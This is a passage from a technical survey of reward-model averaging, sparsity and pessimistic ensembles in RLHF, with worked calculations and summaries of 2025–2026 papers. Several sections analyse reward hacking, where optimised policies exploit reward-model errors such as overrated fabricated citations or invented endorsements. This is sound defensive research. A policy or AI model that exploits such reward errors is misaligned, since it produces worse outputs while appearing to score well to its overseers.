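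Yao and colleagues also tested the penalty on language models. Penalising the last layer raised accuracy by 0.9% when they trained whole reward models based on Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, and by at least 3% when they froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the last layer, on its 2,048 features. The penalised fit kept about 4.5% of the features (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200.

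This is weak evidence that preferences are sparse. The baseline had no penalty on its coefficients, and such a fit will overfit when there are more features than comparisons. A penalty that shrinks all the coefficients without removing any might have helped as much. The number of features kept also rose with the amount of data. If only 92 features mattered, more data should mostly have made the estimates of their coefficients more precise. The increase suggests that the fit keeps as many features as the data can support, and the experiment doesn't show where the number would level off.

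Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a combination of a very large number of features, only a few of which are active on any one text. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model on a small selection of these features. In its case study on truthfulness, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with too many features for people to interpret by hand. Among its features associated with human approval, one tracks calculation and programming, and another tracks privacy and respect.

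These findings are compatible if few features matter for any one prompt but many matter across all prompts. Truthfulness questions are a narrow task. A general assistant also receives requests for code, condolences and medical information, and people judge each by different standards. Yao and colleagues' theory needs a stronger kind of sparsity, in which one short list of features covers every prompt.

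### A reward model with sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build both kinds of sparsity into one reward model. A language model turns each response into 1,024 non-negative factors. The reward is the sum of these factors, each multiplied by a non-negative weight that is the same for all responses. Gamma priors on both the factors and the weights favour small values. The exact posterior is intractable, so they approximate it with Weibull distributions, which are easy to sample from during training. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero helps to switch factors off. Training minimises the log loss plus 10⁻⁵ times the KL divergence between the Weibull distributions and the priors.

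With 40,000 training comparisons and a base model of 2 billion parameters, the accuracies in per cent were:

| | Held-out comparisons | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble of Bradley–Terry models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM, which compresses the features | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Non-negative model | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

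The non-negative model improved on a single ordinary model far more than an ensemble did. It beat the ordinary model by up to 16.7% when 40% of the training labels were corrupted.

It's less clear that sparsity explains the gains. Cutting the multiple to 10⁻⁶, which weakens the priors tenfold, left accuracy on RewardBench essentially unchanged at 72.7%, although Duan and colleagues describe this as the weakest setting overall. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the non-negative design or from the randomness in training. The factors were only partly stable across five runs that varied the seed, the base model or the dataset. Four of seven groups of factors, such as those for safety refusals, appeared every time.

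The results on length are mixed too. On a set of difficult pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Duan and colleagues also optimised policies against the model. Under best-of-K, the ordinary reward led to overoptimisation as the KL divergence grew, while their reward stayed in line with the gold reward. After PPO, two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses from the trained policy and its starting model. The trained policy won 51% of the time and lost 31%, and the rest were ties. On eight standard benchmarks, the individual scores average 67.5% before training and 75.0% after, but a trivia test and a reading test account for nearly all of the gain. The human comparison was with the starting model,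 not with a policy trained against an ordinary reward, so it shows that the reward model is usable but doesn't isolate the effect of sparse factors.

### What a sparse fit leaves out

Sparse methods work badly when many considerations each count a little. Suppose ten features have a coefficient of 0.3 and another 400 have a coefficient of 0.05, and that the differences between responses on these features are independent with variance 1. The ten strong features contribute 0.9 to the variance of the true reward gap, and the 400 weak ones contribute 1.0. With 2,000 comparisons, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.05, as large as the weak coefficients themselves, so a sparse fit will drop most of the weak features. It loses about half of the variance in the true reward gap, although it may still predict better than an overfitted dense model. A method that shrinks every coefficient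 towards zero without removing any would keep part of that signal.

A strong consideration can also disappear if few comparisons test it. Suppose a fabricated citation lowers the true reward by 2, but only 10 of 2,000 comparisons contain one. If the two responses in those pairs are otherwise equal, labellers choose the one without the fabrication 88% of the time. Including the feature lowers the expected log loss by 0.33 on each such pair, or 3.3 in total. If 20 of 2,048 features are already in the subset, the sparsity prior adds a penalty of 5.6 for including one more. At T = 1 the odds are therefore about ten to one against including it, and the averaged coefficient is around −0.18 instead of −2.

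This mistake raises the average log loss on ordinary responses by less than 0.002. But a policy under optimisation could produce fabricated citations in every answer. If they make an answer look more thorough, and the reward model gives 0.3 for thoroughness, each fabrication raises the reward by 0.12 while lowering true quality. Averaging over subsets helps a little, because selecting the single best subset would probably set the coefficient on fabricated citations to exactly zero.

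Sparsity doesn't reliably remove spurious features either. A sparse fit keeps features that predict the labels well for their size. If annotators favour long answers, length is a simple and effective predictor, and it will stay in the model under a penalty that removes a feature for detecting a rare but serious fault.

### Near-copies and the prior

A uniform prior overweights near-copies, and more data don't correct this if all the candidates fit equally well. With nine copies of A and one equally good B, the copies together get 0.9 of the weight and B gets 0.1. B would match the copies' combined weight only if its total loss were lower than A's by T log 9, or about 2.2 at T = 1.

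Splitting the prior evenly between the two groups gives each copy of A a weight of 1/18 and B a weight of 1/2. If the errors of A and B are independent and have the same variance, the error variance of the average falls from 0.82 to 0.5 times that variance.

With real candidates, the developer first has to find the groups, and can do this from the candidates' scores as well as from which pretrained models they share. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, cluster reward functions by how strongly their score differences correlate across pairs of responses, which requires no preference labels. They use the resulting tree only to decide how widely to spread a symmetric prior, but a developer could use the groups directly. It would be sensible to include responses from an already optimised policy, since models that look like copies on ordinary text may score those responses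 differently.

Copies do less harm to sparsity pattern aggregation. If A and B together predict clearly better than either alone, nearly all the weight goes to subsets that contain B and at least one copy of A, and these subsets all make the same predictions. Rigollet and Tsybakov also give a version whose prior selects candidates in whole groups, which can overlap. The logarithm in its bound then depends on the number of groups instead of the number of candidates.

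### When a mixture beats every candidate

Grouping corrects the prior, but exponential weights over single models have a deeper limitation. Suppose 55% of prompts ask for code and 45% for prose. Model A predicts the preferred response with a probability of 80% on code, and is right to be that confident, but has no opinion on prose. Model B is equally good on prose and has no opinion on code. The expected log losses are:

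| | Log loss |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.587 |
| B alone | 0.606 |
| Equal average of the rewards | 0.544 |
| Sum of the rewards | 0.500 |

The sum does best because averaging halves each specialist's reward gaps, and doubling the average would restore them. But exponential weights increasingly concentrate on A. Its lead of 0.019 per comparison adds up to 9.6 after 500 comparisons, which at T = 1 gives expected odds of about 15,000 to 1 in A's favour.

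The Bayesian interpretation of the weights explains why. None of its M hypotheses allows A to be right about code and B about prose, so the formula can only find the least wrong hypothesis. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) gives the general result that when the true model is not among the candidates, Bayesian model averaging ends up selecting the single model closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) adds that this sacrifices the extra expressiveness that models are combined to gain. The same failure occurs when annotators are divided in their preferences.

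*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes George's 1999 argument that averaging suits cases where every model is wrong, because a weighted mixture can approximate truths that no single model can. The mixture has this advantage only while its weights remain spread across several models.

Stacking, which Wolpert introduced in 1992, avoids the problem by choosing the weights that minimise the cross-validated loss of the combination itself. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives it a Bayesian justification. When the true model is not among the candidates, the cross-validated loss approximates the expected loss under the posterior, so minimising it approximates the best Bayesian decision. If the reward models are already trained, the developer only has to find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise the log loss of the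 averaged reward on held-out comparisons. This is a convex problem.

Fitting M − 1 free weights typically adds about (M − 1)/(2n) to the expected log loss, or 0.002 for eight models and 2,000 comparisons. The mixture in the example lowers the loss by 0.043. Stacking can overfit when there are many candidates, in which case Q-aggregation is safer.

### A posterior over mixing weights

A developer can also apply the exponential formula to mixtures. Every possible set of mixing weights then counts as a candidate, with its own prior and log loss. Shen and colleagues do this in Bayesian pairwise merging, a method for adapting a model to one user's preferences. They start with 16 to 29 reward functions, each measuring a different quality of the output, and one policy trained on each. From a user's comparisons they compute a posterior over the mixing weights and a scale factor for how consistently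 the user chooses. They then merge the policies' parameters, using the posterior mean of the weights as the proportions.

They prove that as comparisons accumulate, this posterior concentrates on the mixture with the lowest expected log loss, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The proof assumes that the comparisons are independent and vary in every direction of the reward space. With the two specialists above, the posterior would concentrate on equal weights, because the scale factor makes up for the halved gaps.

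Shen and colleagues control sparsity through the prior, a symmetric Dirichlet distribution whose single parameter determines whether typical weights are nearly equal or concentrated on a few rewards. For summarising radiology reports, with 29 rewards, they set it to about 0.2, which makes typical weights about as concentrated as an even split among six rewards. A value of 1 would correspond to an even split among 15. In an earlier pilot with two simulated users, a value of 1 predicted preferences less well, which is modest evidence for sparsity over rewards in that task. For story-writing, their rule for choosing the parameter gave almost exactly 1.

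With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the merged models beat an equal-weight merge in 91.7% of decided cases for summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. But they won only 28.4%, 44.7% and 43.4% of decided cases against models whose weights came from maximum likelihood, the same fit without the priors. The prior made the weights more stable across different samples of comparisons but somewhat lowered output quality. Language models simulated most of the users, and the experiments didn't test overoptimisation.

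The comparisons affect the weights only through the differences in score between paired responses, so n comparisons can distinguish at most n directions among the possible mixtures, and fewer if the pairs resemble one another. If two reward models give the same score differences on every held-out pair, the data can determine their combined weight but not how to divide it, so the division depends on the prior. The division has no effect on those pairs, but it matters once optimisation moves the policy to responses on which the two models disagree.

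## What optimisation does to the errors of an averaged reward

The theorems on averaging apply only to responses like those that people compared, but optimisation favours any response that the averaged reward scores highly, including those it overrates. Optimising a reward with a very small average error can therefore still produce a bad policy.

Let Q(u) be the mean true quality of responses at percentile u of the reward, with u running from 0 to 1. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected quality of the response chosen by best-of-K is the average of Q(u) with weights K u^(K−1). At K = 64, half of this weight falls on roughly the top 1% of responses. A fault confined to the top 0.1% can change the expected quality by at most 1.6% of its range at K = 16, but by up to 63% at K = 1,000. A held-out set of 2,000 comparisons contains 4,000 responses, so only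 about four would come from that top 0.1%.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a bound that limits the mean error under any new policy to √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the starting policy, where χ² is a divergence that grows quickly when the new policy makes rare responses common. For best-of-K, this factor is K/√(2K − 1), which is 2.9 at K = 16 and 22 at K = 1,000. Suppose one candidate reward model were perfect and the average came within 0.001 of its log loss. For comparisons near 50%, that corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.09 in the reward gap. If the errors were mainly on the responses that best-of-1,000 selects, the mean error on those responses could be as large as 2.

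### Two models that tie on the data

Suppose reward models A and B agree on every ordinary response, and for simplicity all those scores are 0. Responses that end with a list of invented expert endorsements have a true reward of −1. B scores them correctly, but A gives them +2. The starting policy writes such a response once in 100,000 attempts, so there is a 96% chance that 2,000 comparisons contain none. If they contain none, A and B have the same log loss. With a uniform prior, each then gets a weight of 0.5 at any temperature, and the average gives these responses +0.5.

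The optimal policy under a KL penalty would produce the rare response with these probabilities:

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Equal average | 0.15% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| B alone | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A developer who selects one model has an even chance of getting A or B. The average avoids A's immediate collapse but fails once the KL coefficient is low enough. If A had given the rare response less than +1, the average would have scored it below 0, and optimisation would not have favoured it, however strong. If B had made the same mistake as A, the average would have done no better than A alone.

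Exact ties like this are unusual. If A and B also differed slightly on ordinary responses, and A's total loss was 4 lower than B's by luck, A would have 98% of the weight at T = 1. The average score for the rare response would then be +1.95, almost the same as A's own score.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how best-of-K exploits an average. They write the score of reward model j for response y to prompt x as

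r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y),

where q is the true quality, b_j is an offset that depends only on the prompt, and e_j is an error that averages to zero over the responses that the policy might draw. Like any constant for a prompt, the offsets can't change which response wins. With weights w_j that sum to one, the error that matters is z = Σ w_j e_j.

Their main assumption is that z is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy v, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with variance v. The expected overstatement, meaning the chosen response's averaged reward minus its true quality, is then at most

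b̄ + √(2v log K),

where b̄ is the weighted average of the offsets. The proof starts from the fact that the chosen response's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. For any c > 0, the exponential of c times the largest error is at most the sum of the K individual exponentials, and each of those has an expectation of at most exp(c²v/2). The expected largest error is therefore at most (log K)/c + cv/2, which is smallest at c = √(2 log K / v).

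With v = 1, the search term √(2v log K) is 2.4 at K = 16 and 3.7 at K = 1,000. The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the K responses is at most twice the search term. The bound also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors stay centred and sub-Gaussian given everything seen so far. Afrin and Shihab point out that repeated policy training can break this condition, because it moves the policy towards responses on which the reward models are badly calibrated.

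Suppose each e_j is the sum of an error g shared by all M models and an independent individual error u_j. The equal average then has error variance Var(g) + Var(u)/M. After the offsets are removed, the expected variance of the models' scores around their average is Var(u)(M − 1)/M. Disagreement between the models therefore depends on the individual errors, which averaging already reduces, but not on the shared error.

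No analysis of the scores alone can fill this gap. Suppose every reward model adds 1 point for a confident tone. The scores would be the same whether confident answers really are 1 point better or all the models overrate them by 1 point. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding any function of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer key.

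A stronger reward model is a convenient substitute for that evidence, but its own errors distort the measurement. If they are independent of the candidates' errors and have variance τ², they add τ² to the measured variance of the average, which can't be distinguished from shared error. A second reference with independent errors solves the problem, because the covariance between errors measured against one reference and those measured against the other doesn't include τ². In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, estimates based on one reference rose to 1.63 as its noise increased, while those based on two stayed within 0.004 of the true value. Suitable pairs may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as references, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

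### Simulations and tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first simulated Gaussian errors in 120 settings of 50,000 prompts each, with one to eight reward models, 2 to 32 responses per prompt and error correlations from 0 to 0.9. The mean overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the mean loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. Because the simulation was built to satisfy the assumptions, it checks the calculations and shows how loose the bounds are, but it can't show whether real errors behave this way.

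A further test used five real reward models from three families to score responses from two small language models, with a sixth reward model as the reference for quality. Going from one reward model to a particular set of four lowered the overstatement at K = 32 from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Because their errors were correlated, the four models reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent models would have. The test doesn't separate the effect of using more models from the effect of which models were used, and noise in the reference probably makes the errors look more correlated than they are.

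A later test avoided both problems. It covered all 31 combinations of the five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab measured the results on 120 problems they had not used for fitting. With all five reward models available, the share of problems on which each rule chose a correct answer was:

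| Rule | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model on the calibration data | 7.5% |
| Equal average | 10.0% |
| Weights that minimise the estimated error variance | 10.8% |
| A perfect chooser | 36.7% |

The difference between the best single model and the equal average could easily be chance (95% interval from 6.7 points worse to 0.8 points better). The difference in overstatement is much clearer. The single model overstated the chosen answer by 0.104 more than the average did (interval 0.067 to 0.144). Averaged over all the single models, the advantage of using five was 2.8 points (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

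So averaging reliably made the score more accurate, but improved the chosen answers only a little. The language model got 3% of its answers right, so no rule could do much better than the others. The test also didn't include exponential weights.

### How little low temperatures hedge

The bound applies to any fixed weights, so it can show how the temperature affects exploitation. Suppose all the candidates' errors have variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the weighted error is

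v = s² Σ w_j² + ρ s² Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k.

The weights sum to one, so the second sum equals 1 − Σ w_j², and

v = s² [ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w_j²].

The first term is the part that no choice of weights can remove. Only the second depends on the temperature.

Take ρ = 0.6, which is close to what Afrin and Shihab's measurements imply (about 0.55 for their four models and 0.65 for a pair). For the three models with log losses of 0.600, 0.602 and 0.610 on 2,000 comparisons, the results are:

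| Weights | Σ w² | v / s² | Fall in the search term | K with the same search term as one model at K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 | 0% | 16 |
| T = 1 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 1% | 17 |
| T = 4 | 0.600 | 0.840 | 8% | 27 |
| T = 20 | 0.377 | 0.751 | 13% | 40 |
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.733 | 14% | 44 |

At T = 1, the Bayesian temperature for log loss, the average gives almost no more protection than the best-fitting model alone. Its weights depend on how well each candidate predicts ordinary preferences, and 2,000 comparisons can be enough to identify the best predictor with confidence while containing almost no information about the responses that optimisation will find. A temperature suited to prediction may therefore give very little protection against exploitation. Even equal weights protect only modestly here, and averaging an unlimited number of such models would lower the search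 term by just 23%.

Equal weights can also do harm, because they give worse models as much weight as better ones. Suppose two models have errors with standard deviations 1 and d, and the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the equal average is (1 + d² + 1.2d)/4, which exceeds 1 when d is above 1.23, so the average is then worse than the first model alone. If d is above 1.67, giving the second model any positive weight raises the variance.

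The best weights therefore depend on how large and how correlated the errors are on the responses that the policy will produce, but exponential weights use neither. A model with a slightly worse log loss on ordinary comparisons may have much larger errors elsewhere, or smaller ones. Afrin and Shihab derive the weights that minimise the variance, but estimating that variance also requires outside evidence of quality.

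### Errors with heavy tails

The search term grows slowly with K because Gaussian-like errors rarely get very large. It grows faster if the probability of an error above t falls only like exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the reward gained by best-of-K has a bound that grows as (log K)^(1/θ). Going from K = 16 to K = 1,000 multiplies √(log K), the rate for Gaussian-like errors, by 1.6, but multiplies (log K)², the rate for θ = 1/2, by 6.2.

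Gui and colleagues show how the quality of the chosen response changes as K grows, assuming that quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. With Gaussian errors, quality approaches the highest possible level. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, it levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of a power law, it eventually returns to the starting policy's average. A low-quality response needs a slightly larger error than a high-quality one to reach the same extreme score. Under heavy tails, that larger error is almost as probable, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

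Averaging shrinks extreme errors but doesn't change this outcome. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is large, it is likely due to one extreme value rather than two moderately large ones. If two reward models score a response −1 and a third scores it +30, their equal average is about 9.3, and the response will outscore almost any other. Suppose each model's error exceeds t with a probability proportional to 1/t³. If the errors are independent, the equal average of three models has an error above a large t about one-ninth as often as a single model does, but the probability still falls as 1/t³. Quality therefore still declines, but at a larger K.

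A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has heavy tails under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Suppose rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion, and a new policy raises this to one in a thousand. The expected reward rises by at least about 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in a million would give a similar gain with a far smaller divergence. If the high rewards are all errors, the new policy is no better than the starting policy.

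Current reward models may not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found that scores for text from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats for a tiny gain in reward. The search covered a minute fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

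Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails artificially, by raising rewards to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. With these rewards, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. It was much steadier under penalties based on Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The transformation preserves the order of the responses, so it wouldn't affect best-of-K with one reward model, but it would affect an average because the reward model with the most stretched scores would dominate.

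Light tails don't guarantee safety, since errors can depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation with reward models that were probably light-tailed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the case where answers are right or wrong and scores are Gaussian within each group. Let right answers have mean score μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and let wrong answers have a lower mean μ₀ but a larger standard deviation σ₀. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly

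K = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)).

With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the crossover is at about 260. Averaging can move it a long way because the formula puts the spread inside an exponential. If the three models above have the same means and the same correlation of 0.6 within each group, equal weights move the crossover to about 1,950, T = 4 moves it to 745, and T = 1 moves it only to 280. A 14% reduction in the search term can therefore have a larger effect than its size suggests, although the formula is only a rough approximation.

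A decline at small K seems uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation, where three reward models made best-of-K worse than a random choice. Ordinary ranking accuracy and a measure based only on the top scores predicted about equally well where limiting K would help. These results can't show what would happen at K = 1,000, because each prompt had only 32 responses.

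### Softening the choice of response

Exponential weights soften the choice among reward models, and a developer can also soften the choice among responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines a rule that draws K responses and picks response i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/λ). As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-K. As K grows with λ fixed, it approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = λ. The formula looks like the one for exponential weights, but λ controls how much differences in reward between responses to one prompt affect which response is picked, while T controls how much differences in fit between candidate reward models affect their weights.

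Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, get the same rule by adding Gumbel noise to each score and taking the highest, partly to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. They show that if the errors are Gaussian with variance v, then as K increases, the expected error of the chosen response grows without limit under best-of-K but approaches v/λ under the soft rule.

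Here the variance appears without a square root, so averaging has a larger effect than in the search term. With the three models and ρ = 0.6, equal weights lower the expected error by 27%, T = 4 by 16%, and T = 1 still by only about 1%.

If true quality is also Gaussian and independent of the error, the soft rule raises quality by the variance of quality divided by λ. Doubling λ therefore halves both the error and the gain in quality, whereas averaging equally accurate models reduces the error without reducing the gain. Softening the choice of response helps when stronger optimisation would lower quality. It also limits the damage from errors the models share, which averaging cannot do.

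To choose λ, Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. For the soft rule, it looks for the λ at which the proxy's percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected responses, so that a slightly stronger preference for high scores would no longer help. In a test where the proxy ranked the top 5% of responses in reverse, the tuned rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-K for K of 50 or more. Some of their proxies trained on preferences with 25% label noise conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and the best setting was then to ignore the proxy.

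Using a smaller K may work as well. On the six code-generation combinations with bad top scores, Gui and colleagues found that a limit on K, chosen on separate data, raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 points over best-of-32, as did a soft rule based on ranks. Hsu and colleagues instead adjust the rule for each prompt, making it more cautious when many responses score close to the maximum.

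No such rule can make up for a poor reward model. Jain and colleagues cite a lower bound for any method that only samples responses from the starting policy and reads their probabilities and scores. If the reward has root-mean-square error ε, there is a true reward for which the method falls short of a target policy by at least ε√C/4, where C is 1 + χ² for that target. With ε = 0.35 and C = 2, the shortfall is about 0.12.

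### Recomputing the weights on fresh labels

A more direct remedy is to test the candidate reward models on the policy's current responses. The developer samples responses from the partly optimised policy and asks people to compare them. The developer then adds each candidate's loss on the new comparisons to its previous total, recomputes the weights and continues optimising against the new average.

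In the example with invented endorsements, a few labels can correct the averaged reward. Labellers prefer an ordinary response to one with an invented endorsement 73% of the time. B predicts this rate correctly and has an expected log loss of 0.58, compared with 1.59 for A. After ten such comparisons, the expected odds in favour of B are over 20,000 to 1 at T = 1 and about 12 to 1 at T = 4. At T = 4, the average score of the endorsed response falls from +0.5 to about −0.8, and the policy no longer gains by writing it. At T = 20, the odds are only 1.7 to 1, so a high temperature chosen as a hedge also slows the correction.

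If the policy already ends every answer with endorsements, comparing two of its answers can't reveal the problem, because A overrates both by the same amount. Some pairs therefore need to include one of the policy's new answers and an ordinary one, such as a sample from the starting policy.

Recomputing the weights helps only if at least one candidate is right. If A and B both overrate endorsements by 3, fresh labels raise both losses equally and the weights stay the same. The developer can still see the problem in the losses, but has to retrain the reward models to fix it, as Wolf and colleagues did in each round.

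Collecting fresh labels costs money and interrupts training. The labels also go out of date, because further optimisation may lead the policy to a new kind of error. Within each round, the theorems on averaging apply at most to the policy that produced the labelled responses.

Detecting a large difference between candidates takes far fewer labels than proving that the remaining error is small. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the error for the mathematics problems using 80 pairs of answers. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the limit was no tighter than the range of the scores already implied. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

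A developer could try to save labels by choosing prompts on which the candidates disagree. This would help find individual errors like A's but miss the shared ones. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab compared policies trained on high-disagreement prompts with policies trained on random prompts, using the reward models' average to supply the labels in both cases. Over three runs the difference in score was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, which is too wide to show whether the method helps.

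## Weighted averages and pessimistic combinations

Once the weights are set, a weighted average ignores disagreement between the candidates. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a response that all three candidates score 4 gets an average of 4.0, and so does a response that they score 5, 4 and −3. The −3 may be the only sign that the second response exploits an error in the other two candidates, but the policy receives the same reward for both responses. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes this as a classic form of reward hacking, in which a policy trained on an ensemble's mean quickly finds responses that some members, but not all, wrongly score highly.

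Treating the weights as a Bayesian posterior doesn't help by itself. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a posterior over the final layer of a reward model. In the reinforcement learning method they use, each update depends on a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the responses sampled for the same prompt. The advantage is a linear function of the final layer, so averaging it over the posterior produces the same updates as using the single reward model at the posterior's centre. For uncertainty to affect the policy, the developer has to combine the scores in some other way.

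### Rules that lower the score when candidates disagree

Write r̄ for the weighted average Σ w_j r_j. Three common pessimistic combinations are:

- the minimum, min_j r_j
- the variance rule, r̄ − λ Σ w_j (r_j − r̄)², where λ sets the size of the penalty
- the entropic rule, −τ log Σ w_j exp(−r_j/τ), where a smaller τ means more pessimism

All three compare the candidates' scores for one response, so the developer first has to remove the arbitrary constants for each prompt.

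For the response with scores of 5, 4 and −3, the weighted variance is 5.6. With λ = 1/(2τ), a choice explained below, the rules give:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Selection | 5 |
| Weighted average | 4.0 |
| Variance rule, τ = 5 | 3.4 |
| Entropic rule, τ = 5 | 3.2 |
| Variance rule, τ = 1 | 1.2 |
| Entropic rule, τ = 1 | −0.7 |
| Minimum | −3 |

Every rule gives 4 to the response that all three candidates score 4. The disputed response therefore scores higher than the undisputed one under selection, the same under the average, and 0.6 to 7 points lower under the pessimistic rules.

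### An adversary who pays to be pessimistic

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the seemingly arbitrary entropic rule from a simple game and obtains the other rules as special cases. The paper is purely theoretical.

Treat the weights w as a belief about which candidate is right on this response. An imaginary adversary may replace them with any other weights q, and wants to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays τ times the KL divergence from w. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

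min over q of Σ q_j r_j + τ KL(q ‖ w).

Let S = Σ w_j exp(−r_j/τ) and q*_j = w_j exp(−r_j/τ)/S. The total then equals

τ KL(q ‖ q*) − τ log S.

Its minimum is at q = q*, which leaves −τ log S, the entropic rule. In the example with τ = 5, the adversary raises the weight on the score of −3 from 0.10 to 0.34. This lowers the expected reward from 4.0 to 2.1 but adds a penalty of 1.1, for a total of 3.2. With τ = 1, the penalty for changing the weights is small enough that the adversary puts 99.6% of the weight on the −3.

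As τ approaches infinity, the penalty for changing the weights grows until they stay fixed, and the rule returns the average. As τ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the rule returns the minimum. The minimum ignores the weights, so one low score can rule out a response whether the candidate that gave it has a weight of 0.001 or 0.9.

The variance rule comes from expanding the entropic rule in powers of 1/τ:

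r̄ − σ²/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − …,

where σ² is the weighted variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which is negative when the outliers are low. If the belief about the reward is Gaussian with mean μ, every term after the variance vanishes and the pessimistic reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2τ). This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2τ).

The scores in the example are far from Gaussian, with a third cumulant κ₃ of −33.6. The variance rule ignores κ₃ and is too lenient at τ = 5 and τ = 1, but too harsh at lower τ. At τ = 0.2 it gives −10, although no candidate scored the response below −3, while the entropic rule gives −2.5. Hahami and colleagues point out the same defect in an ensemble of ten where eight members score a response highly and two flag it.

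Reversing the signs gives an optimistic version, τ log Σ w_j exp(r_j/τ), which scores the disputed response 4.4 at τ = 5 and 4.7 at τ = 1. This formula follows from a Bayesian interpretation of reinforcement learning, in which rewards are shifted so that none exceeds zero and exp(r/τ) is the probability that a response counts as "optimal". Averaging this probability over the candidate reward models makes uncertainty raise the score. Bayesian reasoning therefore doesn't automatically produce pessimism, and the developer has to choose it to protect against the worst case.

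Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the KL coefficient β so that the developer has one fewer number to tune. They acknowledge that the two have distinct roles and need not be equal. The simplification seems risky because, with β = 0.02, the disputed response would score −2.95, practically the minimum.

A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. If the candidates are a random sample from all the reward models that could fit the data, and their scores are Gaussian, the relative standard error of the variance is √(2/(M − 1)) for M models, or 71% for five. By chance, about 9% of responses would then have an estimated variance less than a quarter of the true value, and optimisation would favour them. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because higher moments are even harder to estimate. The entropic rule tends to give too high a score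 when estimated from a few models, because they often miss the lowest plausible scores.

### Two temperatures

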